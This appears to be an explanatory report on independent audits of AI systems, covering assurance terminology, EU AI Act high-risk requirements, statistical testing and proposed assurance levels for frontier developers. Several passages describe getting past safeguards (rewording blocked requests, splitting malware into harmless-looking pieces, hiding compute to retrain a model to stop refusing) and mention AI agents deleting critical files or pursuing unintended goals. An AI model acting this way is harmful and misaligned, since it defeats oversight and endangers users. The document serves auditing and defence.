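# Independent safety audits of AI systems, and how they bear on investment and market access

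## What is an independent audit of an AI system?

An independent audit of an AI system is a systematic examination of the system, or of the company behind it, by a party that is neither the developer nor its customer. The auditor compares evidence with criteria set in advance and states a conclusion. Accountants examine company accounts in this way, and independent laboratories test household appliances. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge that outsiders scrutinise AI systems less rigorously than consumer products, financial statements or food supply chains.

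A hospital might want to buy an AI triage tool that uses a patient's complaint, vital signs and earlier records to score how urgently they need emergency care. A score that is too low can leave a seriously ill person in the waiting room, and one that is too high takes staff and beds away from others. Hospitals now buy AI routinely. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025, and that 88% of those hospitals had tools from an outside developer other than their patient-record supplier.

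### Developer, customer and outsider

The developer, the hospital or someone with no stake on either side can check the triage tool. The usual names for these arrangements come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for testing and certification in all industries, published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. In a first-party review, the developer checks the tool itself or hires a consultant and controls the work. ISO/IEC also classify review by a product's investors as first-party. Second-party review comes from the user's side, which includes the hospital, a purchasing agency acting for it, and regulators who act for consumers. A third party is independent of the developer and has no interest in the tool as a user.

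Only third-party work can count as an independent audit. An investment fund may learn a great deal by sending its own engineers to inspect a start-up in its portfolio, but under these definitions the inspection is not independent because the fund has a stake in the company.

A hospital that uses an AI system has better reasons than the developer to look for faults, but it often lacks the means. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analysed hospitals' answers to a national survey. In 2024, 70.7% of the hospitals using predictive models said they had checked most or all of them for accuracy, and 56.9% said they had checked for bias. The share unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. The survey did not measure how good the checks were.

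### Evaluation, verification, audit, certification, accreditation

Evaluation is the broadest of these terms. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation running it. For example, the hospital could evaluate the triage tool by running last year's patient records through it and counting the critical cases it missed. Verification means checking whether one specific claim or commitment is true. If the developer claims to have tested the tool on 50,000 visits at six hospitals, an outsider could verify the claim by going through the test records and finding all 50,000. This would not establish whether the tool is safe.

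An audit can draw on both activities, but it also needs a set of requirements fixed in advance. Under ISO/IEC's definition, the auditor gathers information about a product, process or organisation and judges objectively how far it meets those requirements. The definition includes internal audits, which many companies run, so the word "independent" is needed to specify an outside auditor.

A good outside evaluation is not always an audit. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports how well a widely used tool predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, across 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The researchers found large differences between institutions and many false alerts, and they advised hospitals to test the tool locally. The study is useful to buyers, but it leaves each hospital to decide what level of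 performance is good enough, and an auditor needs that standard before starting.

Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard. When the developer makes the statement, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. An audit may come before a certificate, or it may end in a finding that the system fails. Accreditation is official recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. A hospital that sees a certificate in a sales brochure should therefore ask who accredited the certifier. The accrediting body's authority may come from government, contracts or acceptance in the market.

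Writers on AI do not keep to these meanings. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), "audit" covers only the examination of technology, while "assurance" covers both technology and process and suggests voluntary improvement more than punishment. Other researchers call almost any outside test an audit. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) compared AI auditing with practice in aerospace, where an audit has an independent external auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the same level as the requirement. A requirement on the whole aircraft, for example, needs a test of the whole aircraft. They then reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that examine more than the model. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and those that did seldom gave the auditor's position or qualifications. The search ended in late 2024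 and covered only this kind of audit, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. They are still a reason to ask who carried out anything called an AI audit and what they assessed the system against.

### The parts of an audit

Accountants defined the elements of an audit long before AI systems were audited. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes rules for engagements in which a professional examines one party's information to give others confidence in it. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) extends those rules beyond financial statements to subjects such as a company's internal systems or its compliance with a law. Every engagement needs a subject, criteria, evidence, a written conclusion, and readers other than the party being examined.

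For the triage tool, the subject of the audit has to be a particular version with particular settings, used in a particular emergency department over a stated period. A conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only that period.

The criteria are the law, standard or company commitment against which the auditor judges what they find. The IAASB asks for criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and it rules out vague expectations such as "the tool is safe". "The tool flags at least 95 of every 100 patients who need intensive care within a day" could pass, though it would be incomplete on its own, because a tool that flagged everybody would meet it. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, modelled the trade-off between missed illnesses and false alarms. Under their assumptions, AI-assisted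 triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. An auditor can report whether a tool stays within set limits on both, but the hospital or a regulator has to choose those limits.

Evidence is generally stronger when the auditor observes something directly than when staff report it, when a record was made at the time than when someone recalls it later, and when the source is outside the company than when it is inside. The auditor of the triage tool might rerun the developer's tests, watch nurses use the scores during a shift, and compare the scores with what later happened to the patients. If the developer withholds evidence the auditor needs, the auditor cannot give a clean conclusion. The alternatives are a qualified conclusion (the tool meets the criteria except in some respect), an adverse conclusion (it does not meet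 them), or a disclaimer (the auditor declines to conclude anything).

An audit depends on who is meant to read it. Its readers may include the developer but must also include others, who need access to the criteria because a hospital learns little from hearing that a system passed if it cannot find out what the test was.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is the confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives its readers. The IAASB recognises two levels, which differ in how much risk of a wrong conclusion the auditor accepts. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the auditor identifies where the information could be seriously wrong, designs tests for those areas and gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and does less work, sometimes little more than questioning staff and looking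 for inconsistent figures. The conclusion must still raise readers' confidence by more than a trivial amount.

Readers can tell the level of assurance from the wording of the auditor's conclusion. After a reasonable-assurance audit of the triage tool, the auditor might write, "In our opinion, the tool met the hospital's accuracy criteria, in all material respects, from January to June." After a limited-assurance audit, the auditor would write, "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the tool failed to meet the criteria." The first is an opinion about the tool, while the second means only that a shorter search found no serious problem. A hurried reader can easily mistake the second for the first.

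An error is serious, or "material", if it would change the readers' decisions, so the threshold is the same at both levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors test samples, rely on judgement and mostly work with evidence that is persuasive but not conclusive. Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels for the companies that train the most capable models.

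### What the buyer cannot see

Audits address the problem that an AI system's developer knows more about it than outsiders do. The developer of the triage tool knows which patients' data the tool was trained on, which tests it failed and what the engineers changed afterwards. The hospital sees a demonstration and a brochure, and investors and patients may see less.

An earlier version of the sepsis tool scored much lower in outside studies than in those reported by its maker, the US record-system company Epic. Epic reported accuracy between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1.0 means that every patient with sepsis ranks above every patient without it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three outside studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and reports 0.65. Epic's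 figures may have been accurate for its three sites. Results differed so much between hospitals that even the outside average is a poor guide for any single buyer. The updated version did better, at 0.82 to 0.92, but still produced many false alerts.

Published research on triage tools has similar gaps. Ashour and colleagues found good average accuracy (0.874 on the same scale) across four studies of adult emergency patients. But few studies of such tools tested them on patients from elsewhere or reported calibration, which is whether, for example, 10% of the patients given a 10% risk fall ill. A hospital needs both before it can decide which score should send a patient straight to a doctor.

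Brundage and colleagues argue that AI companies could and should disclose more than they do, but that public disclosure would not be enough, for several reasons. Some details are legitimately confidential, including trade secrets and full accounts of a company's safeguards, which would instruct anyone who wanted to get around them. Developers of the most capable models already withhold details of how they think someone might misuse a model to build biological or chemical weapons. Other details take an expert to interpret. Public reports also rarely give the exact conditions of a test or show whether the company softened or left out a bad result. And some systems never reach the public because the developer uses them only in-house.

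An auditor can solve part of this problem by reading the confidential material and publishing only the conclusion, but readers then have to trust the auditor because they can't check the evidence. An audit with modest access may also catch honest mistakes but miss deliberate deception, as Brundage and colleagues concede. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain business if audits spread, which is a reason to read their optimism about audits with some care. The argument about confidentiality does not depend on that optimism.

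### The tool in use and the company behind the model

Suppose the triage tool uses a general-purpose language model, bought from another company, to summarise patients' notes. The model and the tool are then two quite different things to audit.

An audit can examine a triage system as one hospital uses it. The auditor asks whether it works for that hospital's patients, and what nurses do when they disagree with it. Testing the software alone will not answer these questions. Davis and colleagues describe a published audit of melanoma detection systems that measured only the accuracy of the underlying models. They also cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI applied to the model and only 3% to the full system.

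The other is the company that trains the general-purpose model. Thousands of products may depend on that model, and the hospital has no way to inspect it. The auditor examines whether the company's safety and security claims are true, how it protects the model from theft, and who decides that a new version is fit for release. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a business that relies on the model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model itself. Auditing the developer is not enough either, because even a well-run developer cannot know how tired nurses on a night shift will respond to a score.

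The effects of either audit depend on what other people do with it. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity gives no legal or contractual guarantee by itself. An audit can affect market access, the legal or practical permission to sell a system or put it into use. A law can require a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements, before anyone may sell the triage tool, and a hospital can refuse to buy an unaudited tool even where no law requires an audit. An audit can also affect a developer's access to capital. The IAASB mentions bankers among the readers who sometimes insist on an assurance report, and Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that Miles Brundage expects that insurers and investors may come to demand audits of AI companies. A developer with a poor audit, or none, could then pay more for insurance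 and loans, or lose an investor.

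## What does an audit examine when AI is used in a high-risk setting?

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if their failure could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and sets requirements for them. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) describes the Act as one of the most comprehensive attempts to regulate AI. An auditor can use the Act's requirements as criteria even where no law compels an audit.

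No developer has to meet the high-risk requirements yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and the setup of national authorities were behind schedule. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

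### Which uses count as high-risk

*Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists eight high-risk areas. Employment covers software that targets job advertisements, filters applications, evaluates candidates, or helps decide promotions and dismissals. Essential services include credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, decisions on public benefits, and emergency triage. Critical infrastructure covers safety components in road traffic, digital networks and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The other five are biometrics, education, law enforcement, migration and border control, and courts and elections.

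Much medical AI comes under the Act by the other route, which makes an AI system high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. The 2026 amendments narrowed "safety component" to exclude software that serves only efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that closes a gas valve when the pressure rises would still qualify, but software that only reduces pumping costs normally would not.

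Small differences in purpose can change the classification. The European Commission's *Essential Services* classifies a system that ranks emergency patients without diagnosing them as high-risk, but not one that only transcribes emergency calls. Scoring a mortgage applicant's credit is also high-risk, whereas estimating the value of the house is not. A system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits can be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, provided the official also reviews the relevant information in the reports. However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk under Article 6, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. A developer that claims an exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system, and an auditor would start by comparing that document with how customers use the system.

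### Risk management and data

The requirements are in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces as amended. Most of them apply to the provider, usually the company that developed the system. The Act's term for the hospital, bank or employer that uses the system is "deployer".

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider has to identify what could go wrong in intended use and foreseeable misuse, revise the analysis as data come in from customers, and reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". It should eliminate risks through design where technically feasible, and use safeguards, instructions and training for the rest.

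An auditor of the triage tool would ask for the dated list of risks and check how the provider handled a few of them. Suppose the list includes patients who cannot describe their symptoms in the local language. The auditor would look at how the provider estimated that risk, what it changed in the software, and who accepted the remaining risk. If a hospital complained in March that the tool scored these patients too low, there should be a revision after March. Article 9 also requires tests against metrics and thresholds the provider set in advance, so the document setting the thresholds should predate the test results.

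Article 10 requires the data for training and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting in which people will use the system. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the provider's technical file must contain, including where the data came from and how they were selected, cleaned and labelled. For the triage tool, an auditor would compare the age, sex and illnesses of the patients in the training data with those of the patients who come to the emergency department. The auditor would check the labels just as carefully. If the developer labelled patients as "critical" because doctors had admitted them to intensive care, the tool may have learned which patients got a bed, which excludes some who needed one.

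Article 10 also requires the provider to look for biases that could lead to harm or unlawful discrimination. This may require data on ethnicity or health, which EU law specially protects. Since the 2026 amendments, Article 4a lets providers process such data for this purpose if no other data will do, but they must not give other parties access to the data and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. An auditor who arrives a year later may therefore find a report of the bias test but not the data needed to repeat it. It would help if the provider kept the code, the group totals and a record of the deletion.

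### Documentation, logs and instructions

Article 11 requires the provider to write the technical file before selling the system and to keep it up to date. The file must cover the origins of the data, the main design choices and trade-offs, accuracy for particular groups of people, and changes over the system's life. It must also include test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. An auditor should check that the version in the file is the version running in the hospital, since otherwise the rest of the file describes a different product.

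Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. An auditor can then trace a random sample of patients from the input to the score to the nurse's response, though the response may be in the hospital's own records. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the Act also requires the logs to show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

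The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A hospital that kept logs for only six months could not support an audit of a full year. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover the relevant AI systems. An auditor can check this by asking for the logs from a date five months earlier.

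Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metric used to measure it, the known circumstances that could make it perform worse, and the arrangements for human oversight. An auditor would compare these instructions with the test reports to see whether any bad results were left out. It also helps to show a few scores to the nurses or recruiters who work with them and ask what they think the scores mean.

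### Human oversight

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. The deployer must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job.

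A company can easily produce paperwork for this requirement. IAPP warns that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight, and asks for a named reviewer, the decisions that person may take, the event that triggers an intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Buscemi and colleagues list seven checks under human agency and oversight, including manual override and tamper-evident logs. They classify all seven as controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, rather than tests, which measure behaviour. An auditor who ran only these checks could confirm that the triage tool has an override function, but would not learn whether a tired nurse would use it.

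Override logs give only limited evidence of whether nurses check the tool's scores. If nurses overrode none of 10,000 scores, the tool may be excellent or the nurses may have stopped checking. An auditor could better distinguish these explanations by running a simulated shift, inserting some plainly wrong scores and counting how many the nurses catch.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and unexpected conditions. Cybersecurity includes defences against attacks particular to AI, such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err. A system that keeps learning after its release also needs protection against feedback loops, in which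 its biased outputs become later training data.

Tests matter more here than for oversight. The checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes documented error rates and limits, and reports of tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. Buscemi and colleagues add deliberate fault injection, attacks by testers, monitoring for changes in the incoming data, and a check that the model's confidence matches its performance. For the triage tool, an auditor might delete the blood pressure from some records, enter a temperature in Fahrenheit where the tool expects Celsius, and see whether the tool raises an alert or returns a score without warning.

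The Act gives no figure for an appropriate level of accuracy. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and the provider to declare the accuracy achieved. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions. Terms such as "appropriate", "sufficiently representative" and "acceptable" are too vague to audit against, so for now the thresholds have to come from the provider, which has an interest in choosing easy ones. The auditor's best chance to challenge them is in the part of the technical file where the provider must explain why its metrics suit the system. A draft European standard, prEN 18285, should reduce disputes over evidence, since according to the German engineering association VDE it includes the types of evidence needed for each requirement of the Act.

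### A hiring tool and the four-fifths benchmark

Articles 9 to 15 contain no numerical test for discrimination either, but US practice has long had one for hiring. Suppose a screening tool selects 80 of 200 applicants from group A and 42 of 150 from group B. The selection rates are 40% and 28%. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher:

28% ÷ 40% = 0.70

Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. The tool's ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold. It would have reached 0.80 if the tool had selected 48 people from group B, six more than it did. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires an audit based on the same ratio.

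Two decimal places overstate the precision of the ratio. If the applicants are a random sample of those the tool will meet, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.95. The data are fairly good evidence that the tool selects group B less often, but they do not rule out a long-run ratio above 0.80. In small samples, a single selection can move the ratio across the 0.80 benchmark. If the tool selected 8 of 20 applicants from group A and 4 of 15 from group B, the ratio would be 0.67, and one more selection from group B would raise it to 0.83.

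Even a precise ratio leaves out most of what an employer or a regulator wants to know. It does not show why the rates differ. The tool might penalise career breaks that have no bearing on the work, or applicants in one group might more often lack a licence that the job requires. It also does not show whether the tool picks good employees, since a tool that chose at random would score close to 1.0. It leaves out people who never applied because the software did not show them the advertisement. The ratios for women and for older applicants could also both pass even if the ratio for older women would fail.

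An auditor who finds a ratio of 0.70 therefore also has to ask which features drive the scores and whether they relate to the job. Checking the scores against later performance is harder, because the employer sees only how the people it hired perform. Banks have the same problem with credit scores, because they can't observe whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

### How many tests a failure rate needs

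Suppose the developer of the triage tool claims that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 critically ill patients. How many tests must an auditor run without seeing a failure to support that claim?

Imagine a tool that only just falls short, with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000. Its chance of passing any one test is 0.999, and its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 95% confidence, the auditor wants that chance to be no more than 5%:

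0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

Dividing 3 by the failure rate in the claim gives the approximate number of clean tests needed, which here is about 3,000. A tool with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would have at most a 5% chance of getting through that many tests without a failure. A thousand clean tests are too few to support the claim, because a tool that just falls short of it would pass them all 37% of the time. If one failure turns up, the auditor needs about 4,700 tests in all.

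The auditor also needs all 3,000 test cases to be critically ill patients, because the claim is about them. If they make up 2% of emergency visits, finding that many means going through about 150,000 visits.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, so one result gives no information about the next, and that the test cases resemble those in real use. Neither assumption holds well in a hospital. Patients on the same night share the same staff, faulty monitor and flu outbreak, and a software fault that affects one patient will affect every similar patient. If an audit tests 3,000 cases, 100 from each of 30 wards, and cases on the same ward have a modest correlation of 0.05, the standard adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95. The 3,000 cases are then equivalent to only about 500 independent ones, and a result with no failures supports a claim that the failure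 rate is below 6 in 1,000, rather than below 1 in 1,000.

Attackers break the assumption more thoroughly. Someone who finds an input that fools a credit model will submit it again and again, and random testing gives almost no information about how often that will happen. Developers can also undermine the test by fixing each failure and rerunning the same 3,000 cases until all of them pass. The final clean run then mostly shows that they fixed those cases.

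### Outputs, records and internals

How much an auditor can learn depends on what the company lets them see. An auditor who can only run the system and see its outputs can measure error rates, compare results across groups and test how changes to the input affect the output. For example, sending a hiring tool pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name is an inexpensive and powerful test that requires only access to the tool. But the auditor cannot tell whether the developer trained the system on the test cases, or whether customers receive the same version. If the auditor receives a medical system's scores without records of what later happened to the patients, they cannot tell which scores were wrong.

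Documents and logs fill many of these gaps. They can show which tests the developer ran and abandoned, what mix of patients the tool is used on, and what staff did with its scores. Their weakness is that the company wrote or kept them. An auditor can compare one record with another but will have difficulty finding a problem that nobody recorded.

Access to the model's internals means access to its parameters, the numbers that the system learned in training. How much this adds depends on the kind of model. In a simple credit scorecard, an auditor can read off how many points an applicant loses for a recent missed payment. A large neural network has far too many parameters to read this way, but an auditor who has them can search for inputs that cause the model to make errors much more efficiently than by guessing. Access to parameters does not show an auditor how nurses respond to a score.

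The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the order in which notified bodies, the organisations that EU countries designate to carry out outside assessments, examine an AI system. A notified body begins with the technical file. Where relevant and necessary, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if need be. It can demand more evidence or tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own. It may examine the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable means and making a reasoned request. It may also visit the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems. An auditor whom a company hires voluntarily has none of these rights under Annex VII and has to negotiate access in the contract.

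Putting the parameters last is defensible for a triage tool, because an auditor often needs good data from another source more. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects in its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that its members will sometimes need independent, well-documented data sets for additional testing. Outside researchers compared the scores from Epic's sepsis tool with what later happened to patients and found the tool less accurate than Epic had reported. They needed patient records for this, not parameters. The order is harder to defend for security, because a determined attacker may obtain the model even if the auditor can't.

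### When a finding goes stale

An audit finding applies to one version of a system, used with one group of people, over one period. The Act deals most fully with changes that the provider makes. Under Annex VII, a provider whose system is certified by a notified body must report any change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose, and the notified body decides whether to supplement the certificate or require a new assessment. The provider can also describe planned changes in advance, along with how they will be tested, so that the original assessment covers them.

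If the triage tool relies on another company's language model to summarise patients' notes, a new version of that model can change the scores even if the tool's developer has not changed its own code. The amended Act requires the provider and such a supplier to agree in writing on information, technical access and other assistance, unless the supplier's component is free and open-source and is not a general-purpose model. An auditor should read that agreement to see whether the supplier must give notice before changing the model.

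An audit finding can also stop being valid even if the software stays the same. Suppose the triage tool flags 95% of critically ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. In a city hospital where 5% of patients are critically ill, 10,000 visits produce 475 correct alerts and 950 false ones, so one alert in three is right. If a suburban hospital where 1% of patients are critically ill then adopts the tool, 10,000 visits there produce 95 correct alerts and 990 false ones, so about one alert in eleven is right. Nurses there may learn to ignore it. This example assumes that the tool recognises illness equally well in both places, which it may not if the suburban patients are older or the staff write their notes differently.

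The provider may never hear of such a shift, so noticing it is largely up to the deployer. Under Article 26, a hospital must make sure the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose, and must monitor the tool in use. If the hospital has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the tool. An auditor can ask the hospital which figures it watches, how often, and at what value it would switch the tool off.

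Buyers have to check that the test covered the version they use, as well as a population like theirs. The updated version of Epic's sepsis tool did much better in outside testing than the earlier one, so a hospital that relied on the newer results while running the earlier version would expect far too much of it.

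## What does an audit of a frontier AI developer examine?

The company behind the triage tool's language model may run many other models, including some it never sells. Brundage and colleagues have published the most detailed proposal for auditing such companies. It covers frontier developers, which they define as companies whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the best. The auditor would verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Both tasks require non-public information.

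Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audit. Hiring an auditor could mean a few weeks' testing of one model or years of access to everything the company runs.

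### Four kinds of risk

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk. Intentional misuse means using AI to do harm, such as committing fraud, attacking computer networks or building biological weapons. Unintended behaviour includes an AI agent permanently deleting critical files, or a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Information security covers sabotage and the theft of user data or the model itself. Emergent social phenomena are harms that arise from people's interactions with AI and do not fit neatly under misuse or malfunction, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

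To test the list, the researchers compared it with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database. It covered every incident except those unrelated to frontier AI, such as ones involving self-driving cars, and those that did no very significant harm. This is good evidence that the list covers familiar harms, but weak evidence about catastrophes that have not happened yet or thefts that companies have kept quiet. The list deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI.

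Auditors would have more standards to apply to some risks than to others. Developers' policies fully cover information security, but only parts of the other three categories. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI do not cover emergent social phenomena. An auditor could therefore reach a firmer conclusion about whether a company protects its model from theft than about whether its chatbot worsens users' loneliness.

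### Models, hardware and governance

The auditor would examine three parts of the company. The first is its models and systems, including the filters around each model and the versions that only staff or particular customers use. The second is its computing hardware: how many chips the company has, who can access them and what runs on them. The third is governance, which includes who approves a release, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff cut corners.

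Safety auditors count a developer's chips because training a large model takes a great many of them. If the company cannot explain how some of its chips were used, it may have trained a model the auditor has not heard of, or it may not know what its own teams are doing. Auditors also examine governance to decide how far to trust the rest of the evidence. For example, a safety report is less credible if its writer's bonus depended on the launch date.

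Testing only the finished model would miss much of this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. A recent incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face began much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo would benefit if others accepted this argument, because it tests models for developers and is working towards placing staff inside those companies, but the point about timing holds regardless of who does the testing.

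*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that no existing audit proposal checks whether a company's staff understand the systems they are building. This gap matters more as AI does more of the research. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors interview staff, but mainly to learn how the company makes decisions.

### How a correct finding can mislead

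An auditor can be right about one part of a company and still mislead readers about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

An auditor may examine only a company's best-behaved system. Suppose tests show that the company's public chatbot reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks, but its engineers use a stronger research model that has no filters and can edit the company's code. The finding about the chatbot is true, but the research model poses the greater risk.

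The configuration may also change after the audit. For example, a filter might give each request a danger score from 0 to 1 and block anything above 0.5. If biologists complained after the audit that it was blocking legitimate questions, the company might raise the limit to 0.8. Requests that score 0.6 would then get through, even though the model is the same one the auditor tested.

Safe parts can combine into something unsafe. A model may refuse to write a complete piece of malicious software but write each component in a separate conversation, because each looks harmless on its own. An auditor who reads the conversations one at a time will find nothing wrong. Looking only at a model's abilities can also mislead an auditor, since strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe.

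Finally, the company may protect its public product better than the model behind it. Customers may have to log in, accept usage limits and be monitored, while a copy of the model's weights (its learned parameters) sits on a poorly guarded research server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without those protections. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

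### Four levels of assurance

No audit can rule out all these errors cheaply, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels differ in how much the auditor sees and how much they have to take on trust. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find mistakes and carelessness, while those at AAL-3 and AAL-4 also address deliberate deception. The costs below are very uncertain estimates, and the dates for AAL-2 and above assume new investment.

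| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | Estimated cost | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, safety documents, decision records, samples of logs and training data, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
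| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of every model, all training data, any process or decision, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records from the hardware and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The researchers recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They concede that AAL-1 is too limited to count as an audit by the standards of some other industries. They describe AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible.

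### One claim at each level

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building audits around safety claims that an evaluator can verify or falsify. If a developer says, "Our safeguards block most dangerous requests," an auditor cannot test this until someone defines "most" and "dangerous". A better version would be "In all our products, the safeguards block at least 95% of requests for serious help with a cyberattack."

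A safeguard that blocks most individual requests can still fail against a persistent attacker. If each rewording of a blocked request has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 14 times has a better than even chance of success, because 1 − 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.51. Real attackers learn from their failures and may need fewer attempts. The auditor should therefore ask for the share of determined attackers who succeed within a day, as well as the share of requests blocked.

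At AAL-1, a small team spends a few weeks sending its own dangerous requests to one product, with the filters on and off to see how much they contribute. This testing would reveal safeguards that stop only 60% of the requests. If the safeguards stop 97%, the team can report that it found no evidence against the company's claim about that product's safeguards. The team still relies on the company's word that customers get the version it tested, and a more skilled attacker might get more requests through.

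At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, which can reveal whether the company ran several tests and published only the best result. The auditor also checks that the tested model is the one customers use, by means of a statistical signature, a pattern in a model's answers that helps to identify it. The auditor reads release records and asks staff whether anyone waived a check to meet a deadline. Because AAL-2 relies on samples, the auditor can miss problems. If one of the company's 40 products has a broken filter and the auditor examines eight at random, there is an 80% chance of missing it.

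At AAL-3, the auditor doesn't need to sample products, because it can see every deployment, including internal ones, and receives an alert when a filter setting changes. The auditor also checks the company's computing records against the models it has disclosed. If those models account for 98% of a year's use of 100,000 chips, the remaining 2% is equivalent to 2,000 chips running all year. That is too little to hide a training run that needed most of the company's chips, but it could be more than enough to retrain an existing model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

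AAL-4 is meant to catch even small hidden projects by a company that is trying hard to cheat. The company's chips produce cryptographic records of what they run, and inspectors take some chips apart to look for tampering. Several audit teams work independently, and employees can earn rewards for reporting undeclared computing. Brundage and colleagues think this level might eventually let the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety. A completely new method of evasion could still defeat it.

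A higher assurance level makes the auditor's conclusions more reliable but doesn't improve the safeguards. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer's filters block 95% of dangerous requests, and a regulator could still decide that 95% is too low.

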